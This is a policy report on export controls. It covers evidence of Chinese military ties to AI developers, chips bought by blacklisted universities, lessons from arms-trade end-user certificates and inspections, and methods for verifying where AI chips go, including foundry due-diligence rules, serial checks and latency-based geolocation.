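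The US government acted on its suspicions in October 2026 by barring civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek. It also told them to remove products that other companies had built with DeepSeek, according to the Associated Press's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected that Washington was using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to state media (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). A ban shows how seriously a government takes a risk, but it gives outsiders no new evidence to examine.

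A joint report by the select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on 20 November 2026, provided better evidence. This time the committees described individual notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. In July 2026 the military specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise attacks and defence, and asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In May it had sought comments on a project that would use DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families to write software, entirely on an internal network without internet access. In another notice, it asked for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help write medical records.

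These notices are good evidence that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek's models, including for attack training. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used them. The notices also do little to support the official's 2025 claim, because a buyer can run a downloaded model on an isolated network without the developer's help, and the developer could not see what the buyer did with it.

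Airbnb told the same committees that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed an agreement with one. The PLA can likewise use Qwen without any relationship with Alibaba.

The inference also fails in the other direction, since few people would conclude that OpenAI works for the PLA because Chinese military researchers use its models' outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

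The committees' evidence about Zhipu, another Chinese developer, concerns people instead of products. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They inferred with "moderate confidence" that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but did not say what anyone discussed. Such visits could not happen without the company's knowledge. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published, but an outsider cannot count unpublished evidence in support of their findings.

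DeepSeek may well be helping China's military, but the main public evidence that it is doing so willingly is still a statement by an unnamed official.

### Nvidia chips at blacklisted universities

Procurement records can also show what a military-linked institution has bought. In November 2026, CNN reported that at least six Chinese universities on US blacklists had recorded purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, and that two with known military ties had done so within the last few months (Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026)).

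Reuters had examined 26 procurement and corporate records a week earlier. The clearest case described in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. According to a record on the university's website, its management school bought two H200 chips from a little-known local supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. Beihang University, which also has close defence ties, bought four older A800 chips in April.

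Northwestern Polytechnical rented far more than it bought. Its cybersecurity school took two seven-month contracts in January 2026, each for a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. One cost 441,700 yuan. If the server was available around the clock, that is about

441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 5,100 hours) ≈ 10.8 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour.

Another Chinese supplier listed the somewhat weaker H800 at 10 yuan. At these prices, the blacklist doesn't seem to have made renting chips expensive for the university.

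The universities had no obvious reason to invent these purchases, and Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before signing. The records are therefore strong evidence that the universities got the chips or access to them. They are poor evidence of how the universities did this, because Baptista found little information about where the processors came from or where the rented servers were.

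The United States began to allow some H200 exports to China, case by case, only in January 2026, the same month the cybersecurity school awarded its contracts. Those H200s had probably reached China before any licence, unless the servers were abroad. The origin of the A800s is less clear, because Nvidia could lawfully sell them to China until late 2023 and a supplier might have had old stock.

The quantities of restricted chips found in public tenders are tiny. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in university and research-institute contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders with many products and vendors, so searching contract titles for the chip's name would miss them. Public tenders can't provide a reliable estimate of the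 total flow of chips to China's military, because a buyer who wants to hide a purchase can avoid holding a tender.

Outsiders can also easily blame the wrong company. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese firms that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List, including a PLA unit. Some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them, so the count would include a partner that had sold a blacklisted laboratory only printers.

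### American labs with declared defence contracts

The leading US developers' ties to the military are public. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for "warfighting" and administrative uses. An outsider can confirm from the press release that these companies work for a military, but it is much harder to find out what they do for it.

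OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it announced the deal. Outsiders can follow later payments in the federal spending database, which gives a fair idea of scale but describes the work in only a line or two. The database leaves out classified work, and some other use never appears under the lab's name because the military can also reach a model through a contractor or a cloud provider that resells it.

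A lab's usage policy lists the uses it forbids, but outsiders can't see whether a particular contract makes exceptions. Outsiders learned the most about Anthropic's terms in early 2026, when the company and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such disputes are informative because each side has a reason to publish what the other would leave out.

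Staff and board members' careers can reveal an AI company's ties to government and the armed forces. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as a lieutenant colonel in its reserve. If a senior manager at DeepSeek held a commission in the PLA reserve, congressional investigators would certainly mention it. In both countries, such a post proves a personal tie and makes cooperation more likely, but does not show what the company has built.

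### Companies that fought the Pentagon's list

US courts have had to decide how much a tie proves, because some companies have sued to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In the best-known case, the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021, partly because its founder had received a state award for service to "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and partly because the company planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI. A federal judge blocked the listing two months later, noting that hundreds of other business people had received the award and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon then agreed to remove the company.

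The evidence against Xiaomi was true but useless, because it would have been equally true of a great many firms that had nothing to do with the army. A checker can test any record by asking how often it would turn up for a company that doesn't serve the military. Such companies very often have state awards or research grants, but almost never a contract to supply a combat drone.

The Pentagon has also removed companies from the list without a court judgment. AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, sued in August 2024, and the Pentagon dropped it that December. Removal means the government could not or chose not to defend its finding, so a removed company may still have military customers.

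Unlike Xiaomi, the drone maker DJI failed to overturn its listing. Congress had by then replaced the law used against Xiaomi with a broader one, which also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", the policy of drawing civilian firms into military work. In September 2025 a federal judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including the claim that the Communist Party controlled DJI, but upheld the listing because DJI had received state recognition and benefits and its drones had substantial military uses. DJI's policy against military use did not change the result. Under this test, a company can be a "Chinese military company" without intending to help the military, so a seller who finds a customer on the list should read the reasons before drawing conclusions about its conduct.

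### Laws that can compel cooperation

A company's intentions matter less if the state can overrule them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know of it. The US Department of Homeland Security reads the law as binding on all Chinese firms, in a passage quoted by The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025). Even an honest company ordered to help would have to deny it or say nothing, so its denial is weak evidence.

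American law has some of the same features. The government can compel communications providers to help with foreign surveillance, often in secret, and under the Defense Production Act it can require companies to put its contracts first. The main difference is that US companies, unlike Chinese ones, can fight an order before an independent court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock an iPhone.

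The intelligence law is still weak evidence about any one company, because it applies to every firm in China, whether or not the firm has helped the security services. It does show what the state could demand later, so it matters what data the company holds. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek keeps its chatbot users' data on servers in China, where the state could demand it. But someone who runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on a machine in Ohio leaves no such data with the company.

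## What arms exporters learned from end-user certificates

Procurement notices and patents can show a chip seller what a customer has done, but the seller has little more than a promise about what the customer will do with the chips after delivery. Arms exporters have had the same problem for much longer. Their main tool is the end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the final user of the weapons and usually promises not to pass them on without permission.

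### One sale, step by step

Suppose an army wants to buy 2,000 rifles from a foreign manufacturer. Its defence ministry fills in an end-user certificate, and a senior official signs and stamps it. The manufacturer sends the certificate to its own government with its application for an export licence. A private buyer, such as a security firm, writes its own end-user statement instead, which an authority in its country is supposed to certify.

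The licensing authority now has to authenticate the certificate and verify it, two jobs that are easy to confuse. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as establishing that nobody forged or altered the document, and verification as establishing that its contents are true. To authenticate the certificate, the authority checks the signature and stamp with the ministry that supposedly issued it. It should look up the ministry's contact details independently, because a forger can print his own telephone number on the letterhead. Authentication won't detect false statements in a genuine certificate, so the authority also has to verify the contents by finding out whether the army unit exists and wants these rifles.

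The authority next assesses the risk. It compares the names on the certificate with sanctions lists, its records of earlier sales, and press and intelligence reports. An order for 2,000 rifles from an army of 1,500 soldiers would be a bad sign, and so would a civil war in a neighbouring country. The authority then grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. *Post-shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020) reports that Czechia, for example, approves some risky sales only if the buyer agrees in writing to a later inspection.

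When the rifles arrive, the importing government can issue a delivery verification certificate, which confirms that it received them. This guards against diversion on the way, for example if a ship unloads at a different port, but not against what the buyer does with the rifles afterward. A few exporting states therefore send officials to inspect the weapons, often years after delivery, and compare the serial numbers with the delivery list.

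### What a good certificate contains

Over 90 states belong to organisations that have issued guidance on end-user certificates, and Domit and colleagues found that the guidance is consistent on most of the essentials. The table also lists the promises about re-export and inspection, which states word differently and sometimes omit.

| Part of the certificate | What it should contain | What can happen without it |
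|---|---|---|
| Parties | Full names and addresses of the exporter, the end user and any broker | A sanctioned broker escapes notice |
| Goods | Exact type and quantity, with a contract number | A dealer reuses the certificate for another shipment |
| Use | The purpose and, for sensitive goods, the unit or place | Almost any use is consistent with the promise |
| Re-export clause | Whether the buyer may sell, lend or give the goods to anyone else, and whose written consent it needs | The buyer gives the goods away and claims to have kept its word |
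| Consent to inspection | The exporting state's right to see the goods after delivery | The buyer turns the inspectors away |
| Official signature | Name, position, signature and stamp of a competent official, with a date, a unique number and the agency's contact details | The exporting state doesn't know whom to ask about the document |

Real end-user certificates often lack basic information. In 2019 Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-user documents for weapons that were later diverted. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and only 14 gave its full address. Nearly half the certificates had no unique reference number, and some listed the end user simply as "government". One authority issued two documents with the same number five years apart. Almost all the documents included a re-export clause, but in 19 different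 wordings.

These figures come only from sales that went wrong. CAR had no comparable sample of certificates from sales that went well, so the figures don't show how common such faults are in general or that the faults caused the diversion.

### How certificates fail

The simplest fraud is forgery. In July 2006, UN investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets, apparently signed by Burkina Faso's security minister. It had the same date and reference number as a genuine certificate, which the forger had evidently used as a model. The broker had close links to a Hungarian company with no licence to deal in arms, and the company's supposed director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity someone had apparently stolen. Burkina Faso's government later confirmed that the certificate was false,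 so a licensing authority could have exposed the forgery by asking that government about it. A certificate that an official has signed with the list of goods left blank is more dangerous, because the government would confirm that the signature is genuine.

Checking that a certificate is genuine doesn't help if the official who signed it is part of the scheme. In 2000 General Robert Guéï, then the military ruler of Côte d'Ivoire, signed a certificate for five million rounds of Ukrainian ammunition. A UN panel reported the following year that ammunition from this shipment had gone on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. If Ukraine had asked the Ivorian government whether the certificate was genuine, the government could truthfully have said yes. An exporter can protect itself only by asking whether the order makes sense for the buyer and checking later that the buyer still has the goods.

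Sometimes officials accept a plainly defective certificate. CAR found in 2016 that a European state had licensed an export of ammunition even though the broker's name was blacked out on the certificate. The ammunition later turned up with an armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan. The licensing officials needed no special skill to notice the missing name, and they could have refused the licence until they received it.

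The hardest case is a buyer who signs in good faith but later changes his mind, because the authority will find nothing wrong with the certificate. In 2003 Switzerland sold more than 225,000 hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which promised not to re-export them. A year later the Emirates gave some of them to Jordan for counter-terrorism operations. Jordan lost them, and Swiss grenades ended up in Syria. The Swiss considered this a diversion, but their declaration had not defined "re-export" or distinguished it from a gift or loan. In 2012 they changed the wording to rule out transfers without payment as well.

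A buyer's good reputation is a weak safeguard. In December 2015 Bulgaria exported anti-tank weapons to the United States, with a certificate naming the United States as the end user. Less than ten weeks later, CAR investigators documented a missile tube from the shipment in Ramadi, Iraq. They concluded that the United States had apparently supplied such weapons to Syrian opposition forces without Bulgaria's permission, and that Islamic State had then obtained them.

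### Inspections after delivery

The US State Department has run its Blue Lantern programme since 1990 to check the buyers in commercial arms sales. In the 2025 fiscal year it started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* (2026). The year before, it closed 341 cases and judged 123 of them (36 per cent) unfavourable.

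An unfavourable result means that officials could not confirm the facts in the application or found them wrong. The most common reason in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In another 29, officials considered the foreign party unreliable or had damaging information about it. They could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods in 20 cases, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The department can refuse a licence, remove a party from a licence or refer the case for enforcement. It can also add the party to a watch list, which now has about 295,000 entries.

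Switzerland does fewer checks, but they are all physical inspections. The economics ministry's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (SECO, 2025) records 65 inspections in 40 countries from 2012 to the end of 2024, including six in 2024. Officials use a risk matrix that sorts countries into four categories to choose where to inspect. They check finished weapons held by state bodies such as armies and police forces. They leave out ammunition, because soldiers use it up, and private buyers, because they generally resell what they buy. An inspection usually takes six to nine months from start to finish.

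Swiss inspectors have sometimes been unable to account for exported weapons. In Lebanon, they could verify only nine of 40 assault rifles and sub-machine guns, Swissinfo reported. In Jordan, in February 2025, they found slightly more than a third of the materiel, according to an official report cited by Swissinfo. Jordan did not let them see certain weapons, and they found no trace of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*.

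Neither result proves diversion. The Lebanese authorities might have passed the missing guns to somebody else or merely kept the inspectors away from them. Switzerland stopped licensing arms exports to Lebanon without establishing which had happened. This seems the right policy, because if refusing inspection had no consequences, every buyer with something to hide would refuse.

Germany adopted much of the Swiss model. Its first inspection was in India in May 2017. By December 2020, when the pandemic had interrupted the programme, Germany had completed nine inspections and found no violations. On each visit, two officials and a diplomat look at the serial number of every weapon, or of a sample if there are very many, and sometimes take weapons apart. Varisco and colleagues report that Germany could often arrange a visit much faster in countries where the Swiss had already been, because nobody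 had to explain the idea again.

Exporters can lose sales by insisting on inspections. South Africa changed its inspection clause after some buyers refused to accept it and defence firms lobbied the government. Swiss voters relaxed their country's export rules on 29 November 2026, with 54.3 per cent in favour, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Under Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), the government can still demand a signed promise about transfers from a state buyer when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. Keaten (2026), in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*, overstated the change by reporting that buyers would no longer have to sign one. Where the government demands no promise, it also loses the right to inspect, so Swiss inspections may become rarer.

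Inspections also achieve little if nobody acts on what they find. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that in February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken the terms of US arms transfers. These were government-to-government transfers, which Blue Lantern doesn't cover. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that for most of the known incidents, the department could not show that it had ever decided whether the law required a report.

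### Why inspections don't reveal the rate of diversion

It would be wrong to conclude from the Blue Lantern figures that 27 per cent of American arms exports go astray. To begin with, most unfavourable results are not diversions. Only four of the 123 unfavourable cases in 2024 were put down to unauthorised re-export or transfer, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. (The true number might be higher, since some of the 32 parties that refused to cooperate may have had a diversion to hide.)

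The larger problem is that officials don't choose cases at random. They concentrate on unfamiliar buyers, sensitive technology and unusual shipping routes, and in the 2020 fiscal year their checks covered only about 1 per cent of licences and applications, according to the National Law Review. Suppose that they again check 1 per cent of sales and that 27 per cent of the checks are unfavourable. If *u* is the share of unchecked sales that would also have failed, the share of all sales that would fail is

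0.01 × 27% + 0.99 × *u* = 0.27% + 0.99*u*.

The checks measure the first term but give no direct information about *u*. If officials spot trouble well enough to check every bad sale, *u* is zero and the overall rate is 0.27 per cent. If they choose which sales to check no better than chance would, *u* and the overall rate are both 27 per cent. The published figures fit both cases, although the overall rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

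It therefore matters how well an agency chooses its cases, and there is some evidence that agencies choose badly. BIS runs its own end-use checks on the goods it controls, including AI chips. The Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2026) found weaknesses in how BIS identified and selected high-risk shipments that might be diverted to Russia and Belarus.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in its headline, credits the fall in the unfavourable rate from 36 to 27 per cent to better compliance. This may be right, but the State Department also started about a third more checks than the year before, in 12 more countries. If the extra checks were on less suspicious sales, the rate would have fallen even if buyers behaved as before. The regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7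 to 50 per cent, but the region accounted for only about six of the checks started in 2024, so the earlier figure may well represent one unfavourable check out of six.

A random sample would solve this problem. If inspectors chose 300 deliveries at random and found all the weapons in place, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all deliveries had been diverted. Germany's total of nine clean inspections would justify much less confidence, even if Germany had chosen the deliveries at random. If 28 per cent of deliveries violated the rules, nine clean results in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

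An agency could choose a fifth of its inspections at random and use the rest for suspicious deliveries, as long as it published the two sets of results separately. If it inspected only at random, most of its visits would go to honest buyers. The random visits would also catch some buyers who divert arms but have learned to look respectable.

### Rifles, chips and models

Many of the lessons about paperwork also apply to AI chips. A chip seller that receives a certificate through a reseller should contact the named end user directly. Before delivery, while it can still refuse to sell, the seller should get the buyer's consent to inspections. After delivery, the seller has leverage only if the buyer wants something more from it, though a company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips has good reason to let inspectors in.

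The Swiss grenade case shows why a contract that forbids "re-export" should define the term. Otherwise, a buyer can keep the chips in its own data centre, rent them to a customer in another country and claim to have re-exported nothing. The clause should cover rental, loans, gifts and remote access as well as resale, and require the buyer to put the same terms in its contracts with its own customers.

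The arms trade also has an advantage that the chip trade mostly lacks, because its buyers are often governments. A government can break its word, but it is easy to find and will probably want to buy again. Chip buyers are mostly private companies, and many are resellers or cloud providers whose business is to sell chips, or time on them, to others.

According to GAO, the US Commerce Department concluded that firearms were significantly more likely to be diverted when the buyer was not a government, and it found that some had reached Russia through commercial resellers in third countries. Switzerland did not require a written declaration from foreign private companies that receive re-exported Swiss arms until after a case involving a Polish firm and 645,000 rounds of sniper ammunition, according to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024).

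A chip-exporting state could ask the buyer's government to certify the buyer's statement, as good practice in the arms trade recommends for private buyers. The exporter would then have an official to contact. But a government that wants its own AI industry to have the chips might sign too readily, leaving the exporter in the same position as Ukraine with General Guéï's certificate.

The other differences come from the goods themselves. An arms inspection works because a rifle has a serial number and can be in only one place, so an inspector who sees it in the army's storeroom knows that nobody else has it. The table shows how much of this is true of AI.

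| | Rifle | AI chip | Rented compute | Copy of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a checker identifies it | Serial number | Serial number | Customer account and usage records | Comparison of files, but all exact copies match |
| Who can use it | Whoever holds it | Many people, including people abroad | Anyone with access to the account | Anyone with a copy or access to one |
| What an inspector learns by finding it in place | Nobody else has it | Nobody else has the chip, but others may be using it | Nothing about past use without records | Nothing about other copies |
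| How the supplier can stop misuse after delivery | By refusing further sales or support | By refusing further sales or support | By closing the account | It usually can't |

Chips are the most like rifles, because an inspector can count them and check their serial numbers. At a buyer such as Megaspeed, these checks can show that none are missing, which rules out the crudest kind of smuggling. To find out who has been using the chips, the inspector also needs the buyer's customer contracts and access records.

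Rented compute is more like ammunition, which the Swiss don't inspect because nothing is left to see after use. If the company that wants 4,000 chips for ninety days trains a model for a military laboratory, the rental will end well before anyone could complete an inspection on the Swiss timetable, so the provider has to do its checks before and during the rental. It also has to keep records of who logged in and how much computing they used, because these are the only equivalent of a serial number that an investigator will find later.

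Models are the least like weapons, because a thief or a dishonest buyer can copy one and leave the original in place. A delivery verification certificate for a model would confirm that one copy had arrived, but an inspector who found that copy on the right server two years later would still not know whether others existed. Developers such as DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models, have no buyer who could sign a certificate. A developer that wants to control who uses its model has to keep it on computers the developer controls and sell access, so that it can refuse a customer or cut one off. The customer could still resell that access, so the developer also needs a resale clause and a way to notice when a customer breaks it.

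## Checking who receives AI chips and where the chips are

Checks on who receives AI chips can start at the factory, before the chips are delivered. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to produce them. Only a few foundries can make the most advanced chips, so a government has far fewer foundries than buyers to watch. But a customer that deceives a foundry can get advanced chips made to order without dealing with Nvidia.

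### The Sophgo order

In October 2024, TechInsights found TSMC-made silicon in Huawei's AI processors, although the United States had restricted Huawei's access to such chips since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had apparently ordered the silicon. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), whose chairman wrote to BIS about the case in August, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The committee said TSMC produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a figure it took from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

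The committee calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, but Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. Examining the chips can't settle the dispute, because it shows which factory made them but not who passed them on or who knew. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. According to the committee, TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

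The size of the order might have prompted TSMC to ask who would buy so many finished chips. It was harder to tell whether the chips were powerful enough to fall under US export controls. The controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The main threshold for data-centre chips is 4,800, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second just reaches it. Foundries don't need to know a chip's TPP to make it, and they largely relied on customers to supply the figure.

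The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains why foundries found it hard to check a chip's performance. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is difficult to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may also make only part of the product, since a finished chip can contain several dies (single pieces of silicon) that another company joins in one package. Two dies with a TPP of 2,400 each are below the threshold when they leave the foundry but can reach it once they are joined.

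From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company turn it into a more powerful product.

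### Presuming that an advanced chip is controlled

BIS issued its foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects the rule to the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei. The rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip they want to export is a controlled data-centre chip if it was made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology. Unless they can rebut that presumption, they need whatever licence such a chip would require.

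There are three ways to do so. The designer can be one that BIS trusts, the foundry can package the chip itself and count its transistors, or a packaging company that BIS has approved can count them.

| Basis for rebutting the presumption | Who provides the assurance | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved or that meets its criteria for authorisation | The designer isn't in China or another arms-embargoed country, and neither is its ultimate parent |
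| Foundry's count | The foundry, which must package the chip outside those countries | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| Packager's count | A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The count is an estimate. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. For example, if a process fits 150 million per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres has

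150 million × 200 = 30 billion transistors.

One such die in a package reaches the limit, and two would reach twice the limit. The foundry doesn't need the design file to use this method because it already knows the process and the area. The measure of performance is crude, but the customer can't easily lie about it.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 packaging companies. Designers from Taiwan and certain countries friendly to the United States could qualify as "authorised" without prior approval if they had no parent company in an embargoed country and agreed to disclose information about themselves. The foundry reports to BIS every quarter on what it sold them. It also fills in a know-your-customer (KYC) form, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The foundry must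 treat any "yes" it can't explain as a warning sign and investigate before going ahead.

This easier status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for full approval from April to 31 December 2026. After that, an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo from getting unpackaged dies if it had been in force in 2023. Sophgo couldn't have qualified as a trusted designer because it is a Chinese company, and TSMC couldn't have vouched for the transistor count of a package that somebody else would assemble, so TSMC would have needed a licence even if it believed everything Sophgo said.

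Chip makers objected that the rule also covered many harmless chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exempt test chips, small batches of prototypes and chips with fewer than ten billion transistors. It also pointed out that a foundry must have the packager's count before it ships the silicon, when the packager hasn't assembled anything and can only describe what it plans to build. That plan can change, so a second count after packaging would give much better evidence.

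### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exceptions

In 2025 and 2026 it was unclear whether the presumption still applied. The presumption depended on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of export controls from the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The House committee worried that foundries might take this as permission to ignore the foundry rule too, although as far as it knew, TSMC and others were still complying. In June 2026, two senators urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

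BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but it kept the presumption and made it harder to rebut. A transistor count no longer rebuts the presumption, whoever does the counting, if the designer is located in China, Russia or another country that US export rules treat as a concern, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to a Korean trade-press report, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. A designer in these countries needs approval from BIS, or the foundry needs a licence.

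The Korean report describes the worry behind this change. A Chinese company could set up a chip designer in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan. Counting transistors would not expose this, since each piece would be under the limit. The new rule makes BIS look at the designer instead.

Small designers without approved status were the main users of the counting exceptions, so an honest start-up in Singapore now has to go through the same process as a front company, even for a modest chip. A designer in Taiwan with a secret Chinese owner could still pass as authorised.

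### Serial numbers and visits after the sale

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to the five countries on BIS's new list, unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent and the exporter reports the transaction. Before the seller ships the chips, the licence application lets officials ask where they will go, but someone still has to check after delivery whether they stayed there.

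The simplest check after delivery is an inventory, in which the buyer lists the serial numbers and locations of its chips and the seller compares the list with its shipping records. A buyer can fill in the list without having the chips, so the seller also needs to visit. If the buyer has several data centres, the seller should record the serial numbers at all of them on the same day, because the buyer could otherwise move servers between sites so that they are counted twice.

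BIS's own end-use checks, like those on arms, can take place before licensing or after shipment. In some countries, including China, officials need the host government's consent. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. This gives an honest buyer a reason to press its government to cooperate.

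BIS has few officers to do this work. It completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, covering all the goods it controls, not only chips. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. If those dozen had done all 1,500 checks, each would have had to complete one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. Embassy staff and agents from the United States help, but such a schedule leaves little time to take a server apart. The House committee's letter in August 2026 welcomed BIS's plans to expand its enforcement.

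### The stand-in servers in the Supermicro case

A quick visit may not be enough if the buyer is prepared to deceive inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged people tied to Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, with conspiring to divert such servers to China. They allege that inspectors were shown stand-in servers after the real ones had gone elsewhere. They did not charge the company itself when they announced the case.

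The allegation is still useful to checkers because it describes a deception that counting boxes and labels would not catch. An inspector can do better by switching on a random sample of the servers and checking the identity of the chips inside. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips each have a secret digital key. When an inspector sends such a chip a random number, the chip can sign it with this key, which a false label or an empty case can't do. The inspector can then check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

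The inspector doesn't have to test every server. Suppose the company that wanted to rent 4,000 chips had bought them instead, in 500 servers with eight chips each, then sold 50 of the servers and put stand-ins in their place. An inspector who tested 44 servers at random would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one stand-in. The buyer can't be allowed to choose which servers are tested, because it could pick 44 genuine ones.

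### Measuring where a chip is

The same digital key makes it possible to check a chip's rough location without a visit. The checker sets up a computer, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number over the internet, the chip signs it and replies, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go there and back, so

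maximum distance = 200 km per ms × response time ÷ 2.

If the reply arrives within 10 ms, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by fibre. Such a reply to a landmark in Singapore would rule out mainland China, since even Hainan, an island off its southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km away. It would not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the border in Malaysia. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

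The method gives only an upper limit on distance, because cable detours, network congestion and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it has moved. This limitation matters most near a border. To show that a chip is within 150 km of a landmark, the checker needs a reply within 1.5 ms, and many honest operators may have connections that are too slow.

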